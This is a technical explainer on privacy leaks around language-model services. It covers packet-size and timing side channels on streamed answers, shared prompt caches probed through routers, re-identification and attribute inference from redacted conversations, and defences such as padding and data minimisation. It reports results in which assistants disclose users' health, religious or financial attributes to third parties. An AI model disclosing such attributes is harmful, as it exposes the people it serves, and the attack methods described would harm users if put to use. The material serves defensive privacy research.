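The study had far too few unrelated questions to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. It had 11,716 per model, and the published figures imply that the researchers tested on about a fifth of them. A precision of 10.5% at 50% recall and a precision of 2.3% at 10% recall both correspond to one false alarm in roughly 2,340 questions. A projected precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 questions.

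Seeing no false alarms in *n* trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above about 3/*n*, which here is one in 780. At that rate, precision at 10% recall would be 0.8%, so the data are compatible with any precision from 0.8% to 100%. A single false alarm can sharply lower the projected precision, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku, which fell from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10%.

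Showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or made a larger collection for GPT-4o, but it had only about 110,000. Microsoft cautions in its announcement of the attack that the precision figures are projections, limited by the volume and diversity of the data. Real traffic would also contain more near misses than Quora does, such as questions from bank staff about compliance rules.

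This means we can't tell from the study whether mass surveillance of a rare topic would work. The evidence for the leak itself still holds, because the classifiers clearly separated the two groups.

An observer with a narrower target has much better odds. Suppose one in 20 questions to the law firm's assistant is about withdrawing from a deal. If a classifier had 10% recall and a false-positive rate of one in 780, about 80% of its alerts would be correct. Several alerts from the same office in one week would be hard to explain as chance. However, the observer would need examples of the assistant's traffic to train the classifier, which an outsider might struggle to get.

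### Reading an answer from the lengths of its tokens

Whisper Leak's classifiers only sort conversations by topic, but an earlier attack tries to recover the words. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into sentences. A second model reconstructed the later sentences, using the previous reconstruction as context.

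Lengths alone are not enough to recover the text reliably. A sentence with one blank for a four-letter noun and another for a five-letter noun can be completed grammatically in nearly 800,000 ways. The attack works because assistants' answers are predictable, and many begin with stock phrases. The researchers trained their models on GPT-4's answers, which anyone could collect.

In 10,000 test answers from GPT-4, the attack identified the topic of 54.5% of first sentences and closely reconstructed 28.9%. It identified the topic of 38% of whole answers and closely reconstructed 5.5%. In captured traffic, it identified the topic of 38% of first sentences from ChatGPT's website and 17.7% from OpenAI's service for developers, which sent tokens in pairs.

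Weiss and colleagues counted a topic as recovered if a similarity score exceeded 0.5, which is a generous threshold. One original sentence said that certain foods help with mental focus and productivity. The reconstruction said they help with weight loss and inflammation, and it passed with a score of 0.53. An observer would have learned that somebody asked about food and health but been wrong about the reason.

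*NetEcho* uses more of the traffic and a stronger language model. The attacker first becomes an ordinary customer of the same application and saves thousands of conversations with their packet patterns. The program then finds the saved conversations whose patterns are most similar to a victim's. A language model writes text that fits the observed lengths, and the program then improves its guess at the question. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original.

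They also tested whether traffic reveals which of ten legal subjects a conversation is about, using questions about types of contract clause. A classifier identified the subject correctly 81% of the time for GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer service and 93% of the time for DeepSeek's chatbot, compared with 10% by chance. An observer of the Northgate conversation could perhaps learn that it concerned a termination clause, but only if they had prepared for that kind of question in advance. The experiment also assumed every conversation was about one of the ten subjects.

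### The rhythm of speculative decoding

Large models are slow because they produce one token at a time. Speculative decoding speeds them up by having a smaller model draft several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first wrong token and continues from there. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger groups than surprising text, so the pattern of groups depends on what the answer says.

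In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) measured only the gaps between packets. On open-source systems, they could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

Packet sizes were a better signal than the gaps between packets. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) ran a model on a rented server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They identified the right question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from gaps, compared with 2% for random guessing. When they simulated a busy server, accuracy from gaps fell to 6.4%, while accuracy from sizes stayed the same.

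These results come from a setting that kept the model's answers nearly the same each time. When the researchers let the answers vary more, accuracy based on sizes fell from 77.6% to 24%. Rewording the questions also had a large effect. In tests of three other versions of speculative decoding, the attack identified 19% to 40% of questions after training only on differently worded ones. The tests also used a list of 50 known questions, which suits a simple medical chatbot better than a tool for lawyers, whose questions are harder to list in advance.

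Speculative decoding can also leak data to an ordinary user. One version takes its drafts from a store of existing text, so a user who sees several tokens arrive at once knows that the phrase is in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences from a store of 120,000 conversations in three hours. An operator whose model host drafts from customers' past conversations would expose those conversations to other customers.

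### Prompt categories and the tasks of agents

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of inference on the same traffic. They sent 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematics, to ten models, 100 times each. Using only the encrypted answer, a classifier identified the category of new prompts 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Using only the size and timing of the request, a classifier was right 51.7% of the time, largely because a request for a summary includes the text to summarise.

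Agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools, produce more traffic and more distinctive patterns. An image generator, for instance, sends a short description, pauses, then sends a large file. In the Northgate pipeline, a carrier at the firm's server could see a burst of traffic to the router, a small exchange with the calendar company and another burst to the router. It would then know that the assistant had looked something up in a calendar before answering. *ANT* (2026), a dataset for studying such traffic, also records bursts near the start of each step, in which an agent consults its model, uses a tool and examines the result.

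Pouryousef and colleagues ran teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Their classifier identified the task with about 86% accuracy from the whole team's traffic, and with 66.5% to 78% accuracy from one agent's traffic, depending on how the team was organised. Guessing would have given 10%. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier had trained on teams with a different structure. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier was given the start and end of each task, which a carrier watching a busy office would have to work out.

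An observer can also build a profile of a person over time. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a program called AgentPrint to recognise which of 50 agents somebody was using. Its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866. They then inferred each user's occupation from the agents that person used, since a doctor and a programmer rely on different ones. The right category, out of 12, was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include the right category 25% of the time.

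Traffic analysis is difficult in practice. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their own computers, notes that it requires a capture point on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider. Even then, it gives only a probable answer and doesn't identify the user. A carrier already has the capture point and can usually identify the customer from the account, but it would still have to retrain its classifiers whenever a service changed how it sends tokens.

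### Faster answers from a shared cache

An attacker can learn something about another customer's prompts without seeing that customer's traffic. Prompt caching lets a model host reuse key-value data from an earlier prompt when a new one starts with the same tokens, so the new answer begins sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can guess how somebody else's prompt begins, send the guess, and time the first token of the answer. A fast first token suggests somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

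Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the second prompt's response time with that of a fresh random prompt, taking 250 measurements of each kind, and counted a difference only if the statistical evidence was very strong. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers of at least one model. At least five providers made changes after hearing about the results, and some separated the caches of different organisations.

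A router can undo that separation, because the model host sees only the router's account and treats all the router's customers as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this at the end of 2025 with two OpenRouter accounts, one acting as the victim and the other as the attacker. At the host Groq, every test prompt from the second account hit data cached from the first. Timings showed sharing at Fireworks, and at OpenAI 4.8% of the test prompts hit the other account's data. Fahey found no sharing when the two accounts called the hosts directly, or when each used its own host credentials through OpenRouter.

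Responses from Groq and OpenAI include a count of cached tokens, which developers use to check their bills. An attacker could read this count instead of measuring response times, and in Fahey's tests the count was more reliable. In one test at Groq, cached requests even took longer on average than uncached ones.

Someone who knows that a cache is shared is still far from able to read another user's prompt. Fahey's attacker already had the first 3,891 tokens of the victim's prompt. Matching starts at the first token, and *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that it counts only complete blocks of tokens. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts that diverged at token 1,990 shared about 124 of 125 blocks, while two that diverged at token 5 shared none.

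The Northgate question comes at the end of the prompt, after the system prompt, the contract passages and the partner's memo. An attacker would have to know all the text before it to test guesses about the question. The system prompt is easier to attack because it comes first and is the same for every user of an application. An attacker who had the system prompt and a copy of the contract could also check whether anyone at the firm had recently asked about clause 14.

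### Padding, grouping and dummy packets

Service providers can hide sizes by adding random text to each message, hide detail by sending tokens in groups, or add dummy packets that carry no text. The table gives measured effects, where "identification" is the share of 50 known questions that the attacker recognised.

| Measure | Effect on the attack | Cost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on Microsoft's Azure service | AUPRC falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra data with each token | McDonald and Bar Or |
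| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Identification falls close to chance for two decoding methods, and from 100% to about 30% for a third | 5 to 8.7 times as much token data | Wei and colleagues |
| Padding every message to 1,024 bytes | Identification falls to chance | 230 times as much token data | Wei and colleagues |
| Groups of five tokens | AUPRC falls from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o mini, and much further for most other models tested | Text appears in jumps | McDonald and Bar Or |
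| Groups from 20 rounds of decoding | Identification falls from 65% to 9% for one method, and from 100% to 52% for another | Longer waits between pieces of text | Wei and colleagues |
| Dummy packets | AUPRC falls from 98.1% to 93.3% for GPT-4o mini | 2 to 3 times the traffic | McDonald and Bar Or |

The factor of 230 overstates how much padding enlarges packets, because it counts only the text of the tokens, which is a few bytes each, and leaves out the fixed fields around them. With those fields included, padding to 1,024 bytes would roughly quadruple the size of a one-token packet from DeepSeek's developer service and make a three-token packet about a quarter larger.

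Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, even at an AUPRC of 92.9%. The Whisper Leak results offer some support for this, because models that scored between 90% and 94% without padding had projected precisions of at most 2.3% at 10% recall. A drop of a few points can therefore remove most of an attacker's ability to find a rare topic. The same drop gives less protection against an observer who only needs to tell common subjects apart. Padding also leaves the timing visible. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information from the agents' traffic, their classifier still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time.

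Cloudflare added random padding after Weiss and colleagues published their attack. McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers of all 28 models in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI then introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field called "obfuscation" that contains random text, and Mistral adds a similar one called "p". Other providers declined to make changes or never answered. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of messages. *NetEcho*, published in October 2025, describes OpenAI's developer service as unpadded, presumably because its measurements predate the August change.

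A model host's padding protects only the host's own connection. The law firm's application receives the padded answer, removes the padding and streams the text to the lawyer's browser over a second connection. If it sends the tokens one by one, the carrier at the lawyer's end can measure the size of each one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found this weakness in chatbots built on other companies' models, and popular web frameworks had no built-in way to fix it.

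The firm can solve most of the problem by switching off streaming in its own application. The lawyer then waits a few seconds longer, and the carrier sees only the total size of the answer and the time it took. Microsoft also suggests that users choose services without streaming or connect through a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN hides the traffic from the local network, but the VPN company can still measure it.

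### Separate caches

Giving each customer a separate cache stops outsiders from testing guesses, but the host must then process text that customers have in common separately for each one. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that separate caches made the median wait for the first token about 45% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several times longer on smaller models as the load increased. An organisation that sends many similar requests would probably see a smaller slowdown, since its own users can still share a cache.

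Mirage, an alternative to separate caches, keeps the cache shared but delays answers once someone has sent too many different continuations of the same opening. An attacker who is guessing a secret has to send many of these, while ordinary users rarely do. The delay makes a cached prompt look as slow as an uncached one. In tests on three models, three known attacks did almost no better than guessing, and the host could handle up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. But Mirage doesn't disguise the timings of the first few guesses, and an attacker who only wants to know whether anyone has submitted a particular document may need just one.

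Operators can address this without waiting for their model hosts, either by buying directly from a host that separates its customers or by using their own host credentials with the router. Because matching starts at the first token, they can also begin the system prompt with a long, secret random string. An outsider's guess would then fail in the first block, but requests from the firm's lawyers would still match one another.

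## Inferring secrets from redacted text and from many requests

An operator can redact a prompt before sending it to a vendor by removing or masking sensitive parts, such as people's names. Removing personal names wouldn't change the question from the law firm's lawyer, "Does clause 14 let Northgate withdraw from the Halden purchase before 30 June?", because it doesn't mention a person.

An identifier, such as a name or an email address, points to a particular person. An attribute is something true of a person, such as a health condition, a religion or an income. Northgate's possible withdrawal is a confidential fact about a company, and a stranger might pay more for it than for anything personal in the firm's files.

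Suppose the firm masks company names too. The model host then receives a question about whether one unnamed company can withdraw from buying another before 30 June, followed by the contract passages. If a passage mentions two paper mills and a price of 410 million kroner, anyone who finds a news report of the sale can fill in both names.

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured how often facts survive redaction. They took 514 texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. They marked a fact as sensitive if revealing it would break a written security policy, such as one protecting negotiation terms. Eleven language models then redacted the texts, and another model judged which facts a reader could still infer. Masking words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive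 facts. Rewriting the texts removed more of the sensitive facts but also more of the harmless ones. After two rounds, GPT-5 mini had removed 81% of the sensitive facts and 62% of the harmless ones.

Masking a person's name can leave other identifying details in the text. In one of the Enron emails, the writer wants a loan for a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos, on land he expects to buy in mid-January. Even without his name, a local builder could probably recognise the project. *RedactionBench* (2026), which compares 35 models on 200 documents, concludes that context-dependent redaction remains unsolved.

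Automated scores can also overstate how much redacted text reveals. In tests of *BodhiPromptShield*, a word-overlap measure and a language model both rated the facts as intact after redaction. Human judges, who didn't know which texts had been redacted, found that the share of facts a reader could infer had fallen from 100% to between 24% and 53%. An operator should therefore have people check a sample of its redacted prompts.

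### Attributes that nobody stated

Attribute inference means working out something about a person from text that doesn't state it. If a user asks how to register a newborn and whether a landlord in Lagos can raise the rent mid-lease, a reader can guess that the user has a new baby, lives in Lagos and rents their home.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) credits Robin Staab and colleagues with showing in 2023 that language models could infer location, occupation and income from online text with high accuracy. The models mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but a model can read thousands of online histories that no investigator would have time for.

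Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which a user stated a personal characteristic such as age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The table gives the model's precision and recall for each group, where recall is the share of the group's members it correctly identified.

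| Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 76% | 50% |
| Men | 79% | 89% |
| Brazil | 98% | 81% |
| India | 88% | 95% |
| Nigeria | 99% | 75% |
| Pakistan | 98% | 53% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 60% | 69% |
| Aged 45 or over | 0% | 0% |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of a user's history. The country results are less impressive than they look because most Brazilians can be identified by their Portuguese. The filter also targeted statements about the user, so other local clues, such as a currency, probably stayed in the text. But a real vendor would see all these clues too.

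In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including social, economic and clinical ones, from a single conversation.

### What an assistant's helpful replies give away

An assistant can reveal a user's attributes in messages it writes to other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five current models the stored memories of invented users and asked them to answer routine messages, such as a request for hotel or meal preferences. Some memories contained records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes, including diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism and financial distress. A separate model then read only the reply and guessed the attribute. The study excluded cases where the task required the assistant to act on the sensitive records.

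They ran each case five times and counted a leak if any of the five replies revealed the attribute. For inferred leaks, they subtracted the rate at which the reader named the attribute when the sensitive memories were absent. The table gives the results when the reader had one guess per reply. The privacy prompt told the assistant not to overshare.

| Model | Attribute named, ordinary prompt | Attribute inferred, ordinary prompt | Attribute named, privacy prompt | Attribute inferred, privacy prompt |
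|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Many of the clues came from the assistants' requests for things the task didn't require, such as a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, a seat near a restroom, or transport back before sundown on Friday.

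The risk from a single reply is lower than these figures, since each case had five chances to leak. A reply counted as "named" only if it used a word from the attribute's list, so one that mentioned insulin but not diabetes counted as inferred. Some of the gap between the columns therefore comes from obvious hints, though an operator that searches outgoing messages for the word "diabetes" would still miss them.

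Removing the attribute's name from the stored memories hardly helped either. Under the privacy prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked the attribute in 20.6% of cases when the records listed insulin and glucose monitors without naming the disease, and in 21.0% when most of the records named it. The operator of an assistant that books travel or fills in forms should expect the companies that receive those bookings and forms to learn some of what the assistant remembers.

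### From redacted text to a name

Re-identification means finding out who wrote a text. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They used a language model to remove names, links and handles from a summary of each user's posts. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were easier to find than most.

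For larger collections, the researchers used a cheaper method. A model summarises each account, a search over embeddings picks the 100 most similar accounts, and stronger models choose one and check it. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, this method found 45.1% of the matches, and 99% of its answers were correct. An older statistical method, adapted to the same data, found 0.1%.

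In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages. The five best attackers identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, so someone with a stolen log could identify some people offline.

Wen and Li also masked organisations, places and other named entities in a sample of interviews that attackers had been able to solve. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of them, but this rate doesn't apply to all interviews because the sample left out those that no attacker had solved. In a separate study of 1,250 real interviews with people about their use of AI, they could match only 43 (3.4%) to a person.

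The difference between 48% and 3.4% probably comes mostly from how much information about the person is on the web. Little is published about most people's work, but lawyers usually have a biography on their firm's website that lists their specialities and often their past deals, so the lawyer who asked about Northgate is likely to be easier to identify than the average interviewee.

### Twenty bits

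An answer that splits a group in half carries one bit of information. Twenty such answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 people, so singling out one person among a million takes about 20 bits. A clue that fits a share *p* of the group carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a clue that fits one person in 16 carries 4 bits.

Suppose a vendor receives redacted questions from one of a million lawyers, and over several weeks the questions reveal four things about that lawyer. The shares in the table are invented.

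| Clue | Share of lawyers | Bits | Lawyers expected to fit all clues so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on company sales | 1 in 16 | 4 | 62,500 |
| Has an office in Oslo | 1 in 256 | 8 | 244 |
| Trains for marathons | 1 in 32 | 5 | 8 |
| Returned from parental leave this spring | 1 in 64 | 6 | 0.12 |

The four clues add up to 23 bits. On average, 0.12 other lawyers would fit all four by chance, so there is about an 89% chance that the writer is the only lawyer who does. No single clue would worry someone who reviewed the questions one at a time.

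Adding bits in this way assumes that the clues are independent. In general,

bits(*A* and *B*) = −log₂ P(*A*) − log₂ P(*B* | *A*),

where P(*B* | *A*) is the share of people with clue *A* who also have clue *B*. Suppose one lawyer in 200 writes Norwegian. By itself, that clue carries 7.6 bits. If 95% of Oslo lawyers write Norwegian, however, it adds only 0.07 bits once the vendor knows the city. Correlation can also make a dull clue informative. Almost no lawyer in the world writes Norwegian, so failing to do so normally reveals nothing, but it is true of only one Oslo lawyer in 20 and adds 4.3 bits there.

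Experiments with film ratings show that an attacker may need only a few clues to identify someone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the rating histories of 1,000 Netflix users, along with a few ratings from one of them. They shifted half of these ratings by a star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. GPT-5 picked the right history 79% of the time from two ratings, 95% from four and 99% from eight. Finding one user among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so two altered ratings often provide that much.

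Comments on films are harder to match. Lermen and colleagues tried to link people's comments in Reddit's main film forum to their comments in smaller ones, among 9,781 users. With 90% of their matches correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Mentioning a popular film does little to identify someone, and mentioning a second, similar film may add little because people who like one horror film have often seen others.

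### Joining requests into a profile

An observer can combine clues from different requests only if it knows that they concern the same person. A stable user identifier provides that link. The calendar service has the lawyer's account, and the tracing service usually has a user number. Replacing the number with a random code doesn't help if the code stays the same for every request.

An observer without an identifier can still link requests by their text. Every request from the firm's assistant begins with the same system prompt, so the model host can group the firm's traffic even if a router hides the account. The observer can also link requests from an individual lawyer, who repeats phrases, makes the same typing errors and works on the same deals for months. Request times also help, because they show working hours, lunch breaks and holidays.

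Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, measured how well a model host could identify users from the text of their conversations alone. In their scenario, people had used the host under their own accounts and then switched to a service that forwards prompts anonymously. The host computes an embedding of each anonymous conversation and looks for the most similar conversation among those of its known customers.

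The researchers tested this on real conversations with coding agents, after removing file paths, web addresses, user names and project names. The host correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 known users, while wrongly recognising 10% of strangers. In a much larger collection of general chats, it matched up to about 10% of known users at the same rate of false recognition. Programmers are presumably easier to recognise because they keep returning to the same project.

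Whether a 10% match rate is useful depends on who the anonymous users are. If half of 1,000 anonymous users are known customers, the host would correctly identify about 50 of them from general chats, but would also mistake about 50 strangers for known customers. In coding conversations, where the match rate is 60%, it would correctly identify about 300 customers and still mistake about 50 strangers for customers.

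Rewriting prompts in a uniform formal style barely reduced the match rate. Replacing names with placeholders and removing quirks such as emoji and catchphrases also had little effect. One reason is that the attacker needs only one recognisable conversation per user, so a defence has to work on every conversation.

A series of requests can also reveal a business secret. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave research agents questions that required both private company files and web searches. An observer, such as a search company, saw only the web queries. In one example, two queries concern the growth of a retailer's online traffic in 2020, and a third looks for an unrelated statistic of 15%. The observer can infer that the agent found the 15% growth rate in a private file and used it in the third query.

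An agent running on a small model leaked private information in 34% of tasks. Telling it to protect privacy reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less. Training it only to answer more questions correctly raised the rate to 52%, while training that also penalised leaks lowered it to 6.5%.

These rates are close to a worst case. The researchers designed the questions to tempt agents into leaking, and the observer saw every query from one task in order. A partly correct guess also counted as a leak. But when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the inferring and judging on 100 of the tasks, the small model's leakage rate was 52%, compared with 38% with the original observer. Opus may have judged more generously, but it may also have inferred more from the queries.

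### Two halves of a secret

Suppose the law firm gives every deal a number and removes client names from the assistant's traces. The firm's tracing service learns that the client in deal 4471 wants to withdraw from the purchase. Its invoicing service learns that the client in deal 4471 is Northgate. Neither company alone can work out that Northgate wants to withdraw, but together they can by matching the deal number.

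An observer can also match records by time. If a model host receives a redacted question about withdrawing from a purchase, and a calendar service receives a search for "Halden" three seconds later, someone with both logs can guess that they belong together. On a busy day many requests will fall within the same few seconds, but a shared detail such as 30 June would narrow them down.

One party often gets both halves without the vendors colluding. One vendor may buy the other, or both may store data with the same cloud company. An intruder can also break into both, as one attacker apparently did with two of the model hosts in Dragos's study.

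One company can also hold both sets of conversations because it plays two roles. The law firm's router hides the firm's account from the model host, but if some of its lawyers also use the host's own chatbot under their names, the host could compare the two sets as Pham and colleagues did. To notice this, the firm would have to check its staff's private subscriptions as well as its own contracts.

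A company with several services may be able to infer more about its users than it could from chats alone. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches and YouTube histories. The chats were best for inferring age, education and voting preference, Google searches for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Zaman and Garimella tested each source separately, so they didn't measure how much combining them would add. The sources probably overlap a good deal, but a company that had all of them could at least use the best one for each attribute.

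### Wrong guesses and stolen archives

These inferences are guesses, and most vendors may have no reason to make them. In Wen and Li's test, only 18% to 45% of the names suggested by the six strongest attackers with web search were right. A tracing company that sells to law firms would also risk its whole business by snooping on them.

But an attacker can discard weak guesses. When Wen and Li kept only the names that these six attackers gave with high confidence, 89% to 97% were right. This works less well when few of the people in a collection are identifiable. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of the matches with 90% of its answers correct. That would require a false-match rate of about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 users without a match, far too few to measure a rate that low.

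Wrong guesses can also do harm. Someone whom a model wrongly identifies as the author of a redacted complaint may have trouble proving they didn't write it. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama 3.3 misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it often placed Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. If an advertiser used such guesses to decide who sees a job or loan offer, the people it misjudged would never know what they had missed. The lawyer's question about clause 14 may have been a routine check, but a rumour that Northgate wants to withdraw could still unsettle the seller and move a share price.

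Advertising is one possible motive for inferring secrets. Pham and colleagues point out that some AI companies already use conversations to target ads. Even if a vendor has no interest in its customers' secrets, an intruder may, and a vendor with many customers keeps their data in one place. Suppose an intruder steals the redacted conversations of 10,000 users from a tracing company. At Lermen and colleagues' price of $1 to $4 each, trying to identify all of them would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If 3.4% were identified, as with the real interviews, the intruder would have the names and conversations of 340 people, at about $30 to $120 each. The intruder could also keep the data and try the other 9,660 again with a better model.

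## Sending less data to each vendor

An operator has little control over what a vendor does with a request, but it can decide what the request contains. Data minimisation means sending and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this a legal duty for personal data. The duty covers data about the lawyer and anyone named in the contract, but not Northgate's plan to withdraw. A law firm has its own reasons to apply the same rule to its clients' secrets.

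A redaction tool removes what its detector recognises and sends everything else, whereas minimisation sends only what the task needs. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a peanut allergy. The model needs this information to suggest snacks for a hike, but not to write a script that renames files. A tool that removes text by category would remove the allergy from both requests or from neither.

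### A procedure for deciding what to send

An operator can work through its vendors one at a time:

1. Write down the vendor's task in one sentence.
2. List every field the vendor receives now, and mark those it needs for that task.
3. Drop the other fields. If the vendor needs only part of a field, transform it, for example by replacing a street address with a city.
4. Run past questions through the reduced pipeline and compare the answers with the old ones.

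The fourth step matters because people and models are both bad at guessing what a model needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, define the goal as

maximise Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(*R*(*F*(τ(*x*; *a*)))) ≥ γ.

Here *x* is the prompt, and *a* lists an action for each sensitive detail: keep it, generalise it or remove it. τ applies those actions, *F* is the model, *R* puts the original details back into the answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The program first tests each detail separately and keeps any that the answer needs. It then starts from the most heavily reduced prompt and relaxes the action for one detail at a time until the answer's quality reaches γ.

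When GPT-5 answered open-ended prompts, the program could remove 85.7% of the sensitive details and generalise another 8.6%. With a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it could remove only 19.3%. On multiple-choice questions in law and medicine, it could remove 97.1% of the details with GPT-5. These questions were easy for the models, since the researchers kept only those that all nine models had answered correctly five times. The details were also mostly names, places and dates, which seldom affect the answer to a legal question.

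The researchers then asked the models to predict which details they could do without. The models usually kept more than necessary, often generalising a detail that the program could have removed. An operator that asks a model to decide what to send will therefore probably send too much.

### The Northgate pipeline before and after

The table applies the procedure to the law firm's assistant. Stand-ins such as "Company A" replace the names of companies and people.

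| Observer | Task | View before | View after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | Turn text into embeddings | The question; every indexed document | Nothing, because the firm runs an open encoder |
| Vector database | Find the nearest embeddings | Embeddings, matches and perhaps the passages | Nothing, because the firm runs the index |
| Safety filter | Check for prohibited content | The question and the answer | The same, with stand-ins |
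| Router | Forward the request | The whole prompt and the answer | Nothing, because the firm buys from the host directly |
| Model host | Interpret the clause | System prompt, question, clause 14, a definition, the partner's memo, calendar entries, answer | A shorter system prompt, the question, clause 14, the definition, one calendar entry and the answer, all with stand-ins |
| Tracing service | Help engineers find faults | A copy of every step | Step names, durations and error codes |
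| Calendar tool | Return entries | "Halden", an end date of 30 June, the matching entries | A request for all entries from May to August |
| Network carrier | Carry packets | Addresses, sizes, timing | The same, for fewer connections |

The calendar company still holds the entries, but it can't tell which deal somebody asked about or that 30 June matters, because the application now searches the entries for "Halden" on the firm's own server.

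One drawback of removing the router is that the host then sees the firm's account instead of the router's. If the firm worries more about the host than about the router, it might keep the router and send the reduced prompt through it.

The host still learns that one of the firm's clients may want to withdraw from a purchase before 30 June, and a few more clues could identify the deal. The firm could shift all the dates in the prompt by the same number of days and shift them back in the answer. That works for a time limit such as "within 30 days" but can fail if the clause counts working days or refers to a public holiday.

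### Removing names and patterns

Redaction tools generally combine two methods. Rules find text with a fixed format, such as a card number or an email address. An entity recogniser, a model trained on labelled text, finds names of people, organisations and places. The tool then deletes each match or replaces it with a label such as "PERSON".

*BodhiPromptShield* compares several detectors on 300 documents containing personal details and on records of 493 tasks for AI agents. The detectors include Presidio, which is Microsoft's free redaction tool, and a learned detector, which is one of the study's own.

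| Method | Identifiers still readable, documents | Identifiers still readable, agent records | Harmless text kept, documents and agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 67.4% | 11.8% | 98% and 99% |
| Presidio | 52.2% | 8.9% | 97% and 93% |
| A language model told to remove sensitive content | 22.1% | 60.3% | 94% and 93% |
| Learned detector | 7.4% | 1.8% | 80% and 75% |

Presidio did much better on the agent records, where most identifiers were ordinary names and email addresses, while the language model did much worse. Operators therefore can't rely on a published score and have to test detectors on their own documents. The learned detector missed the fewest identifiers but removed a fifth to a quarter of the harmless text. In a contract, that could easily include the words needed to answer the question.

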